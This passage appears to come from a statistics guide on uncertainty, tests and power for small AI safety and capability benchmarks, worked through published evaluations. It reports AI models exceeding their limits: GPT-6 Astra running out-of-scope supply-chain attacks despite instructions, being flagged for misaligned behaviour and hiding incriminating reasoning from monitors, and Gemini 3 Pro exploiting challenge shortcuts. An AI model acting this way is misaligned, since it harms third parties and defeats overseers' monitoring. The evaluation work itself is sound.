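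This fits Anglin's simulations, in which each person wrote several texts, just as each task has several runs. The hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate than resampling people and keeping all their texts when each person had written a moderate number of texts, but it was too conservative when each had written only a few.

### Why a few clusters give too narrow an interval

Resampling whole tasks, known as the cluster bootstrap, gives good intervals when there are many tasks. With few tasks, it gives intervals that are too narrow unless the analyst uses a refined version such as the bootstrap-t (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008).

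The bootstrap interval for ten results was too narrow for two reasons, and with repeated runs, both depend on the number of tasks. With 11 tasks, the bootstrap standard error is about 5% too small, and the multiplier should be 2.23, from the t distribution, instead of 1.96. Correcting both makes the interval 19% wider. Without these corrections, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value roughly 91% of the time, even if the task averages follow a normal distribution. More runs per task make each task's average more precise but don't change either correction.

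Anglin's simulations gave a similar result for intervals computed from formulas, which were accurate only with adjustments to both the sample size and the degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom, here the number of tasks minus one, determine the t multiplier. For a 50% pass rate in the running example, the 95% interval is plus or minus 9.3 points if the analyst ignores clustering, 21.6 with the effective sample size alone, and 24.5 with both adjustments.

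Bowyer and colleagues tested Miller's clustered standard error on simulated benchmarks with 2, 6, 20 and 60 tasks of five questions each. They drew an overall pass rate for each benchmark and let the tasks vary around it. The amount of this variation was also random and implies an average within-task correlation of about 0.6. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave correct coverage on the small benchmarks. With two tasks, the t multiplier would be 12.7, so an interval that uses 1.96 is very likely too narrow.

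Only a Bayesian interval with a separate pass rate for each task had the right coverage at every size. But its prior matched the distribution that generated the data, as it did in the simulation of independent questions. An evaluator with two real tasks has almost no way to check such a prior, so the interval would depend heavily on assumptions about how much tasks vary.

### Eleven tasks and 11,480 robot episodes

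*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests whether models that recognise a danger in chat still avoid it when they control a robot. It ran a very large number of episodes on only 11 tasks, and it reports enough detail to show how much the small number of tasks matters. Each task pairs a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, someone asks the robot to light a candle that stands under a curtain. In another, a lab worker asks it to put anything that needs cooling in the fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is only for reagents.

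Every task comes in six settings. In the first two, the model reads a description, then advises an imagined robot in one and answers as the robot in the other. The third replaces the description with an image. In the fourth, the model writes a complete plan of robot commands. In the last two, it issues one command at a time and sees the result, as a text log in the fifth and as camera images from a simulated robot arm in the sixth. If the model declines the dangerous action, a scripted operator objects up to three times.

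Alt tested six models, with ten runs of every task in every setting. Each of the 11 tasks had a hazardous version and a harmless one, and ten also had a version with a safe way to do the job. Of the resulting 11,520 episodes, Alt excluded 40 in which the two GPT models never caused the spill that one task depends on. Of the remaining 11,480, 3,920 used the hazardous version.

The ten runs of a task used the same object positions and differed only in the model's sampling, so they often agreed. In the candle task, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lit the candle in 0, 0, 9, 6, 0 and 10 of ten runs across the six settings. Alt therefore treated the task as the unit of replication. The intervals come from 10,000 resamples of the 11 tasks, with all of a task's episodes kept together.

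Alt also used an exact sign-flip test. For each task, the test takes the difference in the rate of unsafe actions between two settings. If the change of setting had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test computes the average difference for all 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways of assigning the signs, and the two-sided p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

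When all 11 differences have the same sign, only the observed pattern of signs and its reverse, out of 2,048 possible patterns, are that extreme. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/2,048, or about 0.001, however many episodes there are. With five tasks it is 2/32, or 0.0625, so a five-task benchmark could never reach the usual 0.05 level with this test.

The main comparison reached the minimum. Models took the unsafe action in 14% of episodes in the first chat setting and 47% in the simulator, and the rate rose in all 11 tasks. When Alt left out any one task, the increase stayed between 31 and 36 points. The table compares this result with two of the smaller steps between settings, using two-sided 95% intervals in percentage points. The intervals in the first column assume that all episodes are independent, an assumption Alt did not make.

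| Step | Independent episodes | Task bootstrap | t-interval | Sign-flip p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chat setting to simulator | 28.2 to 37.6 | 22.4 to 42.8 | 21.3 to 47.6 | 0.001 |
| Image to plan | 3.1 to 12.7 | 1.1 to 14.4 | −0.1 to 15.8 | 0.062 |
| Plan to text log | 1.4 to 11.8 | −12.4 to 26.5 | −15.4 to 31.0 | 0.473 |

If episodes were treated as independent, all three increases would look statistically significant. The last one is no longer significant when the task is the unit of analysis, because unsafe episodes increased in some tasks and decreased in others. Going from a plan to the text log raised the number of unsafe episodes from 1 to 34 out of 60 in a task about putting away a knife, but lowered it from 48 to 14 in the candle task. The average across these 11 tasks is therefore a poor guide to the result on a twelfth.

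Whether the increase from image to plan is distinguishable from zero depends on the method. The average increase is 7.9 points, with a standard error of 3.6 across tasks. Multiplying the standard error by the t critical value of 2.23 gives a margin of 7.9 points, and the t-interval just includes zero. The bootstrap interval excludes zero because it uses a smaller standard error and no t correction. In the sign-flip test, 126 of the 2,048 sign patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one, which gives the p-value of 0.062. Alt rightly treats this step as unresolved.

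Whether the interval excludes zero depends on the candle task, which went against the trend, with nine fewer unsafe episodes in the plan setting. Without it, the average increase would be 10.2 points, with a t-interval of 3.3 to 17.0. Dropping a task after seeing its result would be unsound, but there is some reason to doubt this result. A language model scored the answers in both settings. When Alt checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, only three were "unsafe", and Alt disagreed with two of those, both on the candle task. Running more episodes would not fix scoring errors like these.

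Alt reports no measurable increase from chat to the simulator for the three closed-weight models (those whose developers don't release the model files), but the data are still compatible with an increase of 20 points. Pooling episodes gives a change of −1.3 points, while giving each task equal weight gives +4.2, with a t-interval from −14.0 to 22.5. The two estimates differ because excluding the GPT models' episodes left the spill task with fewer results than the others. For the three open-weight models, the increase is 64.8 points, and its t-interval starts at 47.6.

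There may be fewer than 11 independent tasks. Two of them involve pouring the same bacterial culture down a sink and differ mainly in how much work the robot does beforehand. In the simulator, models poured it out in 28 of 60 episodes in one task and 25 of 60 in the other. If those results agree because the tasks are so similar, the two tasks form a cluster, and resampling them separately makes the interval slightly too narrow.

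### Five long tasks out of 228

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, accounts for similarity between tasks by grouping similar ones into families. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For the interval, it uses a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task, and it fits a new curve to each resample.

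METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the upper end is more than six times the lower. The suite has 228 tasks, which is large for an agent evaluation, but only five of them take 16 hours or longer. When a model completes nearly all the short tasks, those tasks provide little information about where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends mostly on the longest tasks.

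If METR resampled its 228 tasks one at a time with replacement, ignoring task families, each resample would typically include between one and ten long tasks, counting repeats. Accounting for families of similar tasks would make that number vary more. Running the five long tasks a hundred times each would give precise success rates for those tasks, but the upper end of the curve would still depend on only five tasks.

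### Differences between test setups

An interval can include a source of variation only if the evaluator varied it. All the runs in a benchmark usually share one harness, one set of instructions and one scoring method. Because there is only one of each, no resampling scheme can estimate how much the result would change with a different one.

Li and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the same tasks in two harnesses, OpenClaw and Google's Gemini CLI. With instructions for each service but no general safety rules, the model took unsafe actions in 18% of runs on OpenClaw and 48% on Gemini CLI. The two-sided 95% intervals, 11% to 27% and 34% to 63%, do not overlap. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to Gemini CLI's safety checker, which allows an action by default if the checker fails to start.

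The gap varies with the instructions and the model, so evaluators can't add a fixed amount to every interval. It fell to ten points when the general safety rules were also in place. For the Claude and GPT models, the difference between OpenClaw and their developers' own harnesses was at most three points with full instructions. Alt ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through two harnesses on an earlier version of the robot tasks and found similar numbers of unsafe episodes in the simulator, 35 with one and 38 with the other.

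Alt states that neither the 11 tasks nor the six models are a random sample. Resampling the tasks shows how much the result would vary across tasks of the kind Alt wrote, but it can't show the rate for hazards the tasks don't cover or for other models.

In a joint test from June 2026 with 12 tasks, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea found that two test setups gave different safe-completion rates for the same agents. More runs would make each setup's rate more precise, but they wouldn't show which setup is closer to the conditions in which people will use the agents.

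## When can a small benchmark tell two models apart?

When two models attempt the same network under the same conditions, both pass rates have sampling error, so the gap between them is less certain than either rate. On AISI's range The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With only 10 attempts per model, a gap of three could easily be luck.

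### Separate runs and Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap this large if the two models are equally good. The 20 runs contain nine finishes. If both models had the same chance of finishing, those nine finishes could have fallen on any nine of the 20 runs with equal probability. The probability that exactly k of them fall among GPT-5.5's ten runs is

C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

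For k = 3 this is 120 × 210 / 167,960, or 15.0%. Adding the probabilities for two, one and zero finishes gives 18.5%. An equally uneven split against Mythos Preview is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37. Two equally good models would often produce a split this uneven.

With ten runs per model, the results are compatible with no difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and also with a very large one. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a two-sided 95% interval for the difference from 12 percentage points in GPT-5.5's favour to 60 points in Mythos Preview's favour.

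To find the test's power, suppose the true rates are 30% and 60%. With ten runs each, the weaker model's score determines how high the stronger model must score for a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

| Weaker model's score | Chance of that score | Stronger model needs | Chance of that | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 5 or more | 83.4% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 7 or more | 38.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 8 or more | 16.7% | 3.9% |
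| 3 | 26.7% | 9 or more | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 10 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 10 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The last column adds up to a power of 12%. Seven out of eight such comparisons would fail to detect a doubling of the completion rate. The few that detected it would exaggerate it, because every significant result in the table has a gap of at least 50 points and the true gap is 30.

Small benchmarks have trouble telling models apart partly because Fisher's test is conservative at small sample sizes. If two models both had a true rate of 50% and each were run ten times, the test would find a significant difference only 1.3% of the time, not 5%. But the difference between 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 wouldn't be significant under a less conservative test either. The ordinary normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.18.

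For planning, the normal approximation gives the number of runs per model needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p̄ is their average. The term with 1.96 is the gap needed for significance. The term with 0.84 adds enough margin for the observed gap to reach significance 80% of the time. Detecting a difference between 30% and 60% takes 42 runs per model, or 49 with a standard correction for Fisher's test, which is conservative. Smaller gaps need many more runs. By the uncorrected formula, 30% against 50% takes 93 runs per model, and 30% against 40% takes 356.

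Very few runs can reveal a very large gap between two models. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished none. Mathur doesn't give the number of Sol's attempts, but two would be enough to tell the models apart. If the models were equally good, the chance that the only two failures in 14 runs were both Sol's would be 1 in 91 (p = 0.011). With only one attempt by Sol, the chance would be 1 in 13 (p = 0.077).

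### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. This is stricter than a test of the difference. For independent results, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If both models' scores have the same standard error, the standard error of the gap between them is 1.41 times as large, so the gap is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × 1.41, or 2.77, times the standard error of one score. The two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96, or 3.92, times that standard error. A gap between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

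Suppose one model passes 40 of 100 independent cases and another passes 56. The normal approximation, which is adequate here, gives two-sided 95% intervals of 30.4% to 49.6% and 46.3% to 65.7%. These overlap by about three points, but the interval for the difference, 2.3 to 29.7 points, excludes zero. Counting the models as different only if their separate intervals don't overlap amounts to testing at roughly the 0.6% level instead of the 5% level.

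Calling two models different whenever one's score lies outside the other's interval produces too many false positives, because it treats the first score as exact. Two equally good models would appear different about 17% of the time.

### The same tasks for both models

When two models attempt the same tasks, the results come in pairs. Fisher's test ignores the pairing, which can waste most of the information.

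In the earlier example of 200 tasks, models A and B had ten discordant pairs, of which A won seven and B won three. McNemar's exact test uses only those ten. If the models are equally good, a task on which they differ is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of seven or more heads in ten tosses is

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 17.2%

Doubling this probability to include seven or more tails gives a two-sided p-value of 0.34. The sign-flip test in Alt's robot study reduces to this calculation when each task's difference is either one pass or zero.

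If one model passes five tasks that the other fails, and the reverse never happens, the p-value is 0.0625. With six such tasks it is 0.031. So at the usual 5% level, a comparison can't be significant with five or fewer discordant pairs (tasks that one model passes and the other fails), however many tasks the benchmark has. In AISI's suite of short hacking tasks, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 differed on one of the six longest tasks under the tight token limit. For a significant difference on those six alone, one model would have had to pass them all and the other fail them all.

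The table shows how the power grows if the better model truly wins 75% of the discordant pairs.

| Discordant pairs | Least uneven significant split | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0% |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 18% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 24% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 62% |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 80% |
| 40 | 27 to 13 | 90% |

An evaluator can choose the number of tasks, but the number of discordant pairs also depends on how often the models disagree. If two models disagree on one task in ten, 200 tasks will yield about 20 discordant pairs, and 300 will yield about 30. If they disagree on one task in twenty, as A and B did, an evaluator needs about 600 tasks to get 30 discordant pairs.

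Pairing still helps a great deal. The standard error of the difference between A's 157 passes and B's 153 is 4.2 percentage points if the results are treated as independent, and 1.6 points with the pairing. The two-sided 95% interval narrows from (−6.2, 10.2) points to (−1.1, 5.1). If A had passed all ten of the items on which the models differed, the scores would have been 160 and 150. McNemar's test would then give a p-value of 0.002, while Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, would give about 0.28.

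Miller explains the gain through the correlation between the two models' scores. The variance of the difference is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

and the covariance is positive when the models tend to find the same tasks hard. If the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for this case, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12.) Miller calls this reduction "free", since it needs no extra runs, and recommends that technical reports publish the paired differences and the correlation.

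Ten runs of each model on one range can't be paired in this way, because no run of GPT-5.5 corresponds to any particular run of Mythos Preview. For tasks with several runs per model, the natural unit is the difference between the two models' average rates on each task, and the sign-flip test works on these differences.

### Gemini 3 Pro on twelve hard challenges

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares models on the 12 "hard" challenges from a set of 50 hacking challenges. Each is suited to a professional and tests one skill, such as writing an exploit for a known weakness. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, against 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models.

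Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.069, but it is the wrong test because the challenges were the same. McNemar's test needs the results for each challenge, which the report doesn't give. The totals still narrow the possibilities to two, since Gemini 3 Pro failed only one challenge:

- If the older models failed that challenge too, Gemini 3 Pro won five discordant pairs and lost none. The p-value is 0.0625.
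- If the older models solved it, Gemini 3 Pro won six and lost one. The p-value is 0.125.

Either way, the improvement just misses significance at the usual 5% level. Five wins without a loss is the strongest result these totals allow, and it is still fair evidence of progress. A sixth win would make the result significant.

Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges it solved. Google DeepMind counted both as solved because its experts read the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier. Counting these two as failures gives 9 of 12 against 6 of 12, with a Fisher p-value of 0.40 and a McNemar p-value between 0.25 and 0.51, depending on which challenges the older models solved. Removing the two challenges for every model gives a McNemar p-value between 0.0625 and 0.375. The evidence for a general improvement therefore depends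 a good deal on two expert judgements, though these seem reasonable.

The rule for "solved" complicates the comparison further. A challenge counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and the number of attempts differed between models. For a challenge that a model solves in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, where N is the number of attempts:

| Model | Attempts per hard challenge | Chance of "solved" at a 1% success rate |
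|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 50 | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 86.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the advantage of more attempts than Deep Think, but it had fewer than 2.5 Pro and Flash. Google DeepMind lists "increased attempt budgets" among Gemini 3 Pro's advantages, which doesn't match the figures for 2.5 Pro and Flash. It also gave Gemini 3 Pro longer attempts and extra tools, including web search, and warns that the results are not a strict like-for-like comparison.

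Under this rule, a discordant pair may itself be noise. A challenge counts as solved after one success in 75 attempts and as unsolved after none in 100, but Fisher's test on those two counts gives a p-value of 0.43. The rule can also hide a real difference, because a model that solves a challenge in 70 of 75 attempts gets the same credit as one that solves it once. Gemini 3 Pro's score rests on about 900 attempts, and the number of successes on each challenge would show much more clearly how it compares with its predecessors on these particular 12.

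Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 newer challenges that require an attack from start to finish, and the model solved none. A set that every model fails can't rank models, because it yields no discordant pairs.

With more challenges, the totals alone can be enough to tell two models apart. The security lab Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the benchmark as real-world attack tasks against current software and hardware, with no planted weakness. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

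The comparison is least favourable to Astra if it solved none of the 34 challenges that Sol solved, which would make 120 discordant pairs, split 86 to 34. Even then the p-value is below 0.00001, provided the challenges are reasonably independent. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, so the result gives no direct evidence about which is better at that level.

### Why rare events limit large studies

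A large study can have as little power as a small one if the outcome is rare. The next table gives the number of cases per model needed to detect a doubling in the outcome's rate with 80% power, calculated with the planning formula for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| True rates | Cases per model | Expected events, both models together |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 | 38 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 | 60 |
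| 5% and 10% | 435 | 65 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 | 70 |

The number of cases rises 55-fold from top to bottom, but the number of events doesn't even double. When events are rare, the precision of the ratio between two rates depends almost entirely on how many events there are. If a and b are the two counts, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is about

√(1/a + 1/b)

and the numbers of cases hardly matter.

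Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran into this problem despite careful planning. They tested whether access to language models helps novices carry out the laboratory steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76) or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and try each of five tasks as often as they liked. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

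The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Anyone who dropped out counted as not completing them. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's test of whether the models help and got a p-value of 0.759. (A two-sided test gives about 0.75.) With nine completions in total, the group with language models would have needed at least eight for the result to be significant at the 5% level. A split of seven to two would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.087.

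The researchers had expected many more completions. In their power analysis, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would succeed, which required about 75 people per group for 90% power. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%. Those rates would have required about 118 people per group, according to the planning formula adapted to a one-sided test and 90% power.

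Hong and colleagues estimate that, given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, their study had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so these ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%. The study would have missed a near-doubling of the success rate about two times in three. Detecting a full doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, with 80% power in a two-sided test would take about 320 people per group.

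The risk ratio, the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79, with a two-sided 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that the models cut completions by three quarters or more than doubled them. If the same four and five completions had come from groups of 10,000 people each, the interval would still run from about 0.2 to 3.0.

The trial is more informative about the absolute difference in success rates. Newcombe's method gives an interval from 9.9 percentage points lower with language models to 6.9 points higher, which excludes the 22-point increase that Hong and colleagues had planned for. The interval doesn't exclude a doubling, because doubling such a low rate adds only a few points. So the trial supports a finding of "no large effect" only if "large" means many more successful novices rather than a large multiple of a low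 success rate.

Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This interval is for a single task, and it has the same upper limit as the interval for the whole sequence by coincidence. Pooling the tasks helps because the individual tasks had more successes than the whole sequence. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (one-sided p = 0.059).

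The pooled estimate is still compatible with a reduction of about a quarter and with a rise to 2.6 times the base rate, and it depends on a statistical model chosen after the fact. Participants with language models also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the study tracked, more of them reached the step than participants without language models, although people who reach one step are more likely to reach the next. The paper's conclusion that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion fairly describes the nine completions, but the trial had too little power to establish that the effect is small. Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered and warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

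A far larger evaluation produced enough rare events to compare two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Gooding reports 34 flags in 54,218 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol.

If both models attempted the same tasks and no task received more than one flag per model, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0002 or less. The ratio of the flag rates is 0.47, with a two-sided 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.70. The precision of both results comes from the 107 flags. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the models' behaviour may not explain all of it. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so if the flags relied partly on that reasoning,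 some of the fall in the flag rate could come from missed cases.

### Percentages without run counts

In September 2026, AISI reported how often three OpenAI models attacked software outside the scope of a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through software the target relies on) in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The test was entirely simulated and took place before Astra's release, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off.

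The coverage gives no run counts. If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks for Astra and 3 for Sol. This is inferred from the rounded percentages, and larger numbers such as 96 also fit. If the models had different numbers of runs, the counts could be as low as 7 in 24 for Astra and 1 in 16 for Sol.

| Possible counts | Astra | Sol | Two-sided Fisher p-value |
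|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of runs | 14 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 0.006 |
| Smallest possible numbers | 7 of 24 | 1 of 16 | 0.11 |

The same two percentages can therefore be strong or weak evidence of a difference. Both p-values assume independent runs. If the runs came from several attempts at each of a few scenarios, the evidence would be weaker in both cases.

AISI summarises the finding as Astra attacking "more frequently than previous OpenAI models". If each model had 48 runs, the data would support that claim against both older models but wouldn't separate the older two from each other. Comparing three attacks in 48 runs with none in 48 gives a p-value of 0.24, and a model with no attacks in 48 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 6% (the one-sided 95% upper bound).

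An earlier AISI test of Astra did come with counts, which Gooding relays from the system card. The model attempted out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly prohibited internet access. This compares two sets of instructions for one model, but the same statistics apply to comparing two models. The difference is 11.6 percentage points, with a two-sided 95% interval of about 8.7 to 14.5 if the samples are independent. Even if clustering made every ten samples carry only as much information as one independent sample, the result would be equivalent to about 6 in 50 against 0 in 50, and Fisher's test would still give a p-value of 0.027.

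## When does a score show that a threshold was met or missed?

When an evaluator compares a model's score with a fixed threshold instead of another model's score, only the first model's score has sampling error. This makes the comparison easier, but a model whose true pass rate is near the threshold can still score on the wrong side of it by chance.

AI companies have tied safety measures to such comparisons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks from their most advanced models, and every policy that METR studied for the original 2024 edition used capability thresholds. Companies usually describe such a threshold in words, for example as the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher. To test for it, they choose benchmarks and set a numerical bar on each. Statistics can help show whether a model's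 true rate is above the bar, but not whether the bar is set at the right level.

### How step size moves a bar

With ten pass/fail cases, the score moves in steps of 10 percentage points, so a model can score exactly 50%. A threshold of "at least 50%" therefore requires five passes, while "more than 50%" requires six. A model with a true pass rate of exactly 50% meets the first threshold 62% of the time and the second 38% of the time.

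With 45 cases, each pass adds 2.2 points, and no score equals 50% because 22 passes give 48.9% and 23 give 51.1%. Both wordings therefore require 23 passes, which a model with a true pass rate of 50% reaches exactly half the time.

The table gives the chance that a model's score is reported as over the bar.

| Cases and rule | True rate 40% | True rate 50% | True rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases, at least 50% (5 or more passes) | 36.7% | 62.3% | 83.4% |
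| 10 cases, more than 50% (6 or more) | 16.6% | 37.7% | 63.3% |
| 20 cases, at least 50% (10 or more) | 24.5% | 58.8% | 87.2% |
| 20 cases, more than 50% (11 or more) | 12.8% | 41.2% | 75.5% |
| 45 cases, either wording (23 or more) | 8.6% | 50.0% | 91.4% |

Each row is part of the rule's operating characteristic, the chance of a "crossed" verdict at every possible true rate. With a perfect test, this chance would jump from 0% to 100% exactly at the threshold. With ten cases it rises slowly, so the test often gives the wrong verdict for models whose true rate is 10 percentage points from the threshold.

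A small benchmark has few possible scores, so different percentage thresholds can require the same number of passes. With ten cases, "at least 71%" and "at least 80%" both require eight passes. With five cases, "at least 50%" requires three passes, or 60%. Stating the threshold in the policy as a number of passes avoids this ambiguity.

### Three ways to compare a score with a bar

The simplest rule compares the point estimate, which is the observed score, with the bar. It always gives a verdict. Two stricter rules use one-sided 95% confidence bounds:

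- The test establishes that the model is over the bar if the lower bound on its true rate is above the bar.
- The test rules out that the model is over the bar if the upper bound is below the bar.

On a benchmark with ten cases and a threshold of 50%, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 60.6% for nine passes and 49.3% for eight. The upper bound is 39.4% for one pass and 50.7% for two. So only 9 or 10 passes show that the threshold was met, only 0 or 1 show that it was missed, and scores from 2 to 8 are inconclusive.

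The choice of interval method matters for scores next to these limits. Wilson's one-sided 95% lower bound for 8 passes in 10 is 54.1%, which would count as crossing a 50% threshold. But a model with a true pass rate of exactly 50% gets eight or more passes in ten 5.5% of the time, so the false-alarm rate would be slightly over the stated 5%.

More cases narrow the range of inconclusive scores. With 45 independent cases, 16 or fewer passes rule out a true rate of 50% or more, and 29 or more establish a rate above 50%. Scores from 17 to 28 passes (38% to 62%) are inconclusive, instead of scores from 20% to 80%.

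When the bar is low, a small test may be unable to show that a model falls below it. If the bar is 20%, five passes in ten cases are enough to show that a model's true rate is above it, but even zero passes don't show that the rate is below it. A model with a true rate of 20% has a 10.7% chance of passing none of the ten cases, which is more than the permitted 5%. Ruling out a rate of 20% takes 14 cases without a pass, since 13 still leave a chance of 5.5%.

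An evaluator can also combine rules. Ding and colleagues required both an observed rejection rate of at least 3% and a lower bound above 1%.

### Who has to prove what

The choice between the two bounds depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer must apply safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold, it needs them unless the upper bound is below the threshold. If safeguards are required only once someone shows that the model is over the threshold, the developer can go without them until the lower bound is over it. The table shows how often each rule would trigger safeguards with ten cases and a threshold of 50%.

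| Safeguards apply if | Passes that trigger them | True rate 20% | True rate 50% | True rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is above 50% | 6 to 10 | 0.6% | 37.7% | 96.7% |
| The lower bound is above 50% | 9 or 10 | Under 0.1% | 1.1% | 37.6% |
| The upper bound is not below 50% | 2 to 10 | 62.4% | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |

Under the lower-bound rule, a model with a true rate of 80% would go without safeguards 62% of the time. That would almost never happen under the upper-bound rule, but a model with a true rate of only 20% would be subject to safeguards 62% of the time.

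The burden of proof also affects how much a developer gains from more testing. Under the upper-bound rule, a larger test helps the developer. Going from ten cases to 45 cuts the chance of unnecessary safeguards for the 20% model from 62.4% to 0.4%. Under the lower-bound rule, the developer benefits from a small test because it is more likely to miss a dangerous model.

At least in principle, Google DeepMind puts the burden on showing safety, so it applies mitigations if it can't rule out that a model has reached one of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. It also allows a safety margin for uncertainty in its threat models and evaluations, but doesn't say how large it is.

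Google DeepMind's judgement on Gemini 3 Pro shows how much ruling out a critical level can depend on a few cases. The model solved 11 of 12 challenges, which put it over an alert threshold meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the critical level because it had solved none of 13 harder challenges. The one-sided 95% upper bound for 0 in 13 is 20.6%. A model that could solve one in ten challenges of that kind would still fail all 13 a quarter of the time. Ruling out a 10% rate at the same confidence level would take 29 failures without a success. Security experts would have to judge whether a 10% rate is dangerous, but this test doesn't show that the rate is lower.

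### 21 of 45 coding problems

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 sets a threshold on 45 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each problem should take an engineer more than an hour. A model meets the threshold if its pass rate, averaged over ten trials, is above 50%. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 problems (46.7%), which Anthropic described as just below the threshold.

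If these were 45 independent results from a single trial, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be 59.9%. A model with a true rate of 50% would solve 21 or fewer problems 38% of the time. The score would fall in the undecided range of 17 to 28.

Averaging over ten trials makes the steps in the score smaller, though the test still contains only 45 problems. With 450 runs, one more pass moves the score by 0.2 points instead of 2.2. A score of exactly 50% becomes possible at 225 passes, so the model needs 226 to exceed the threshold.

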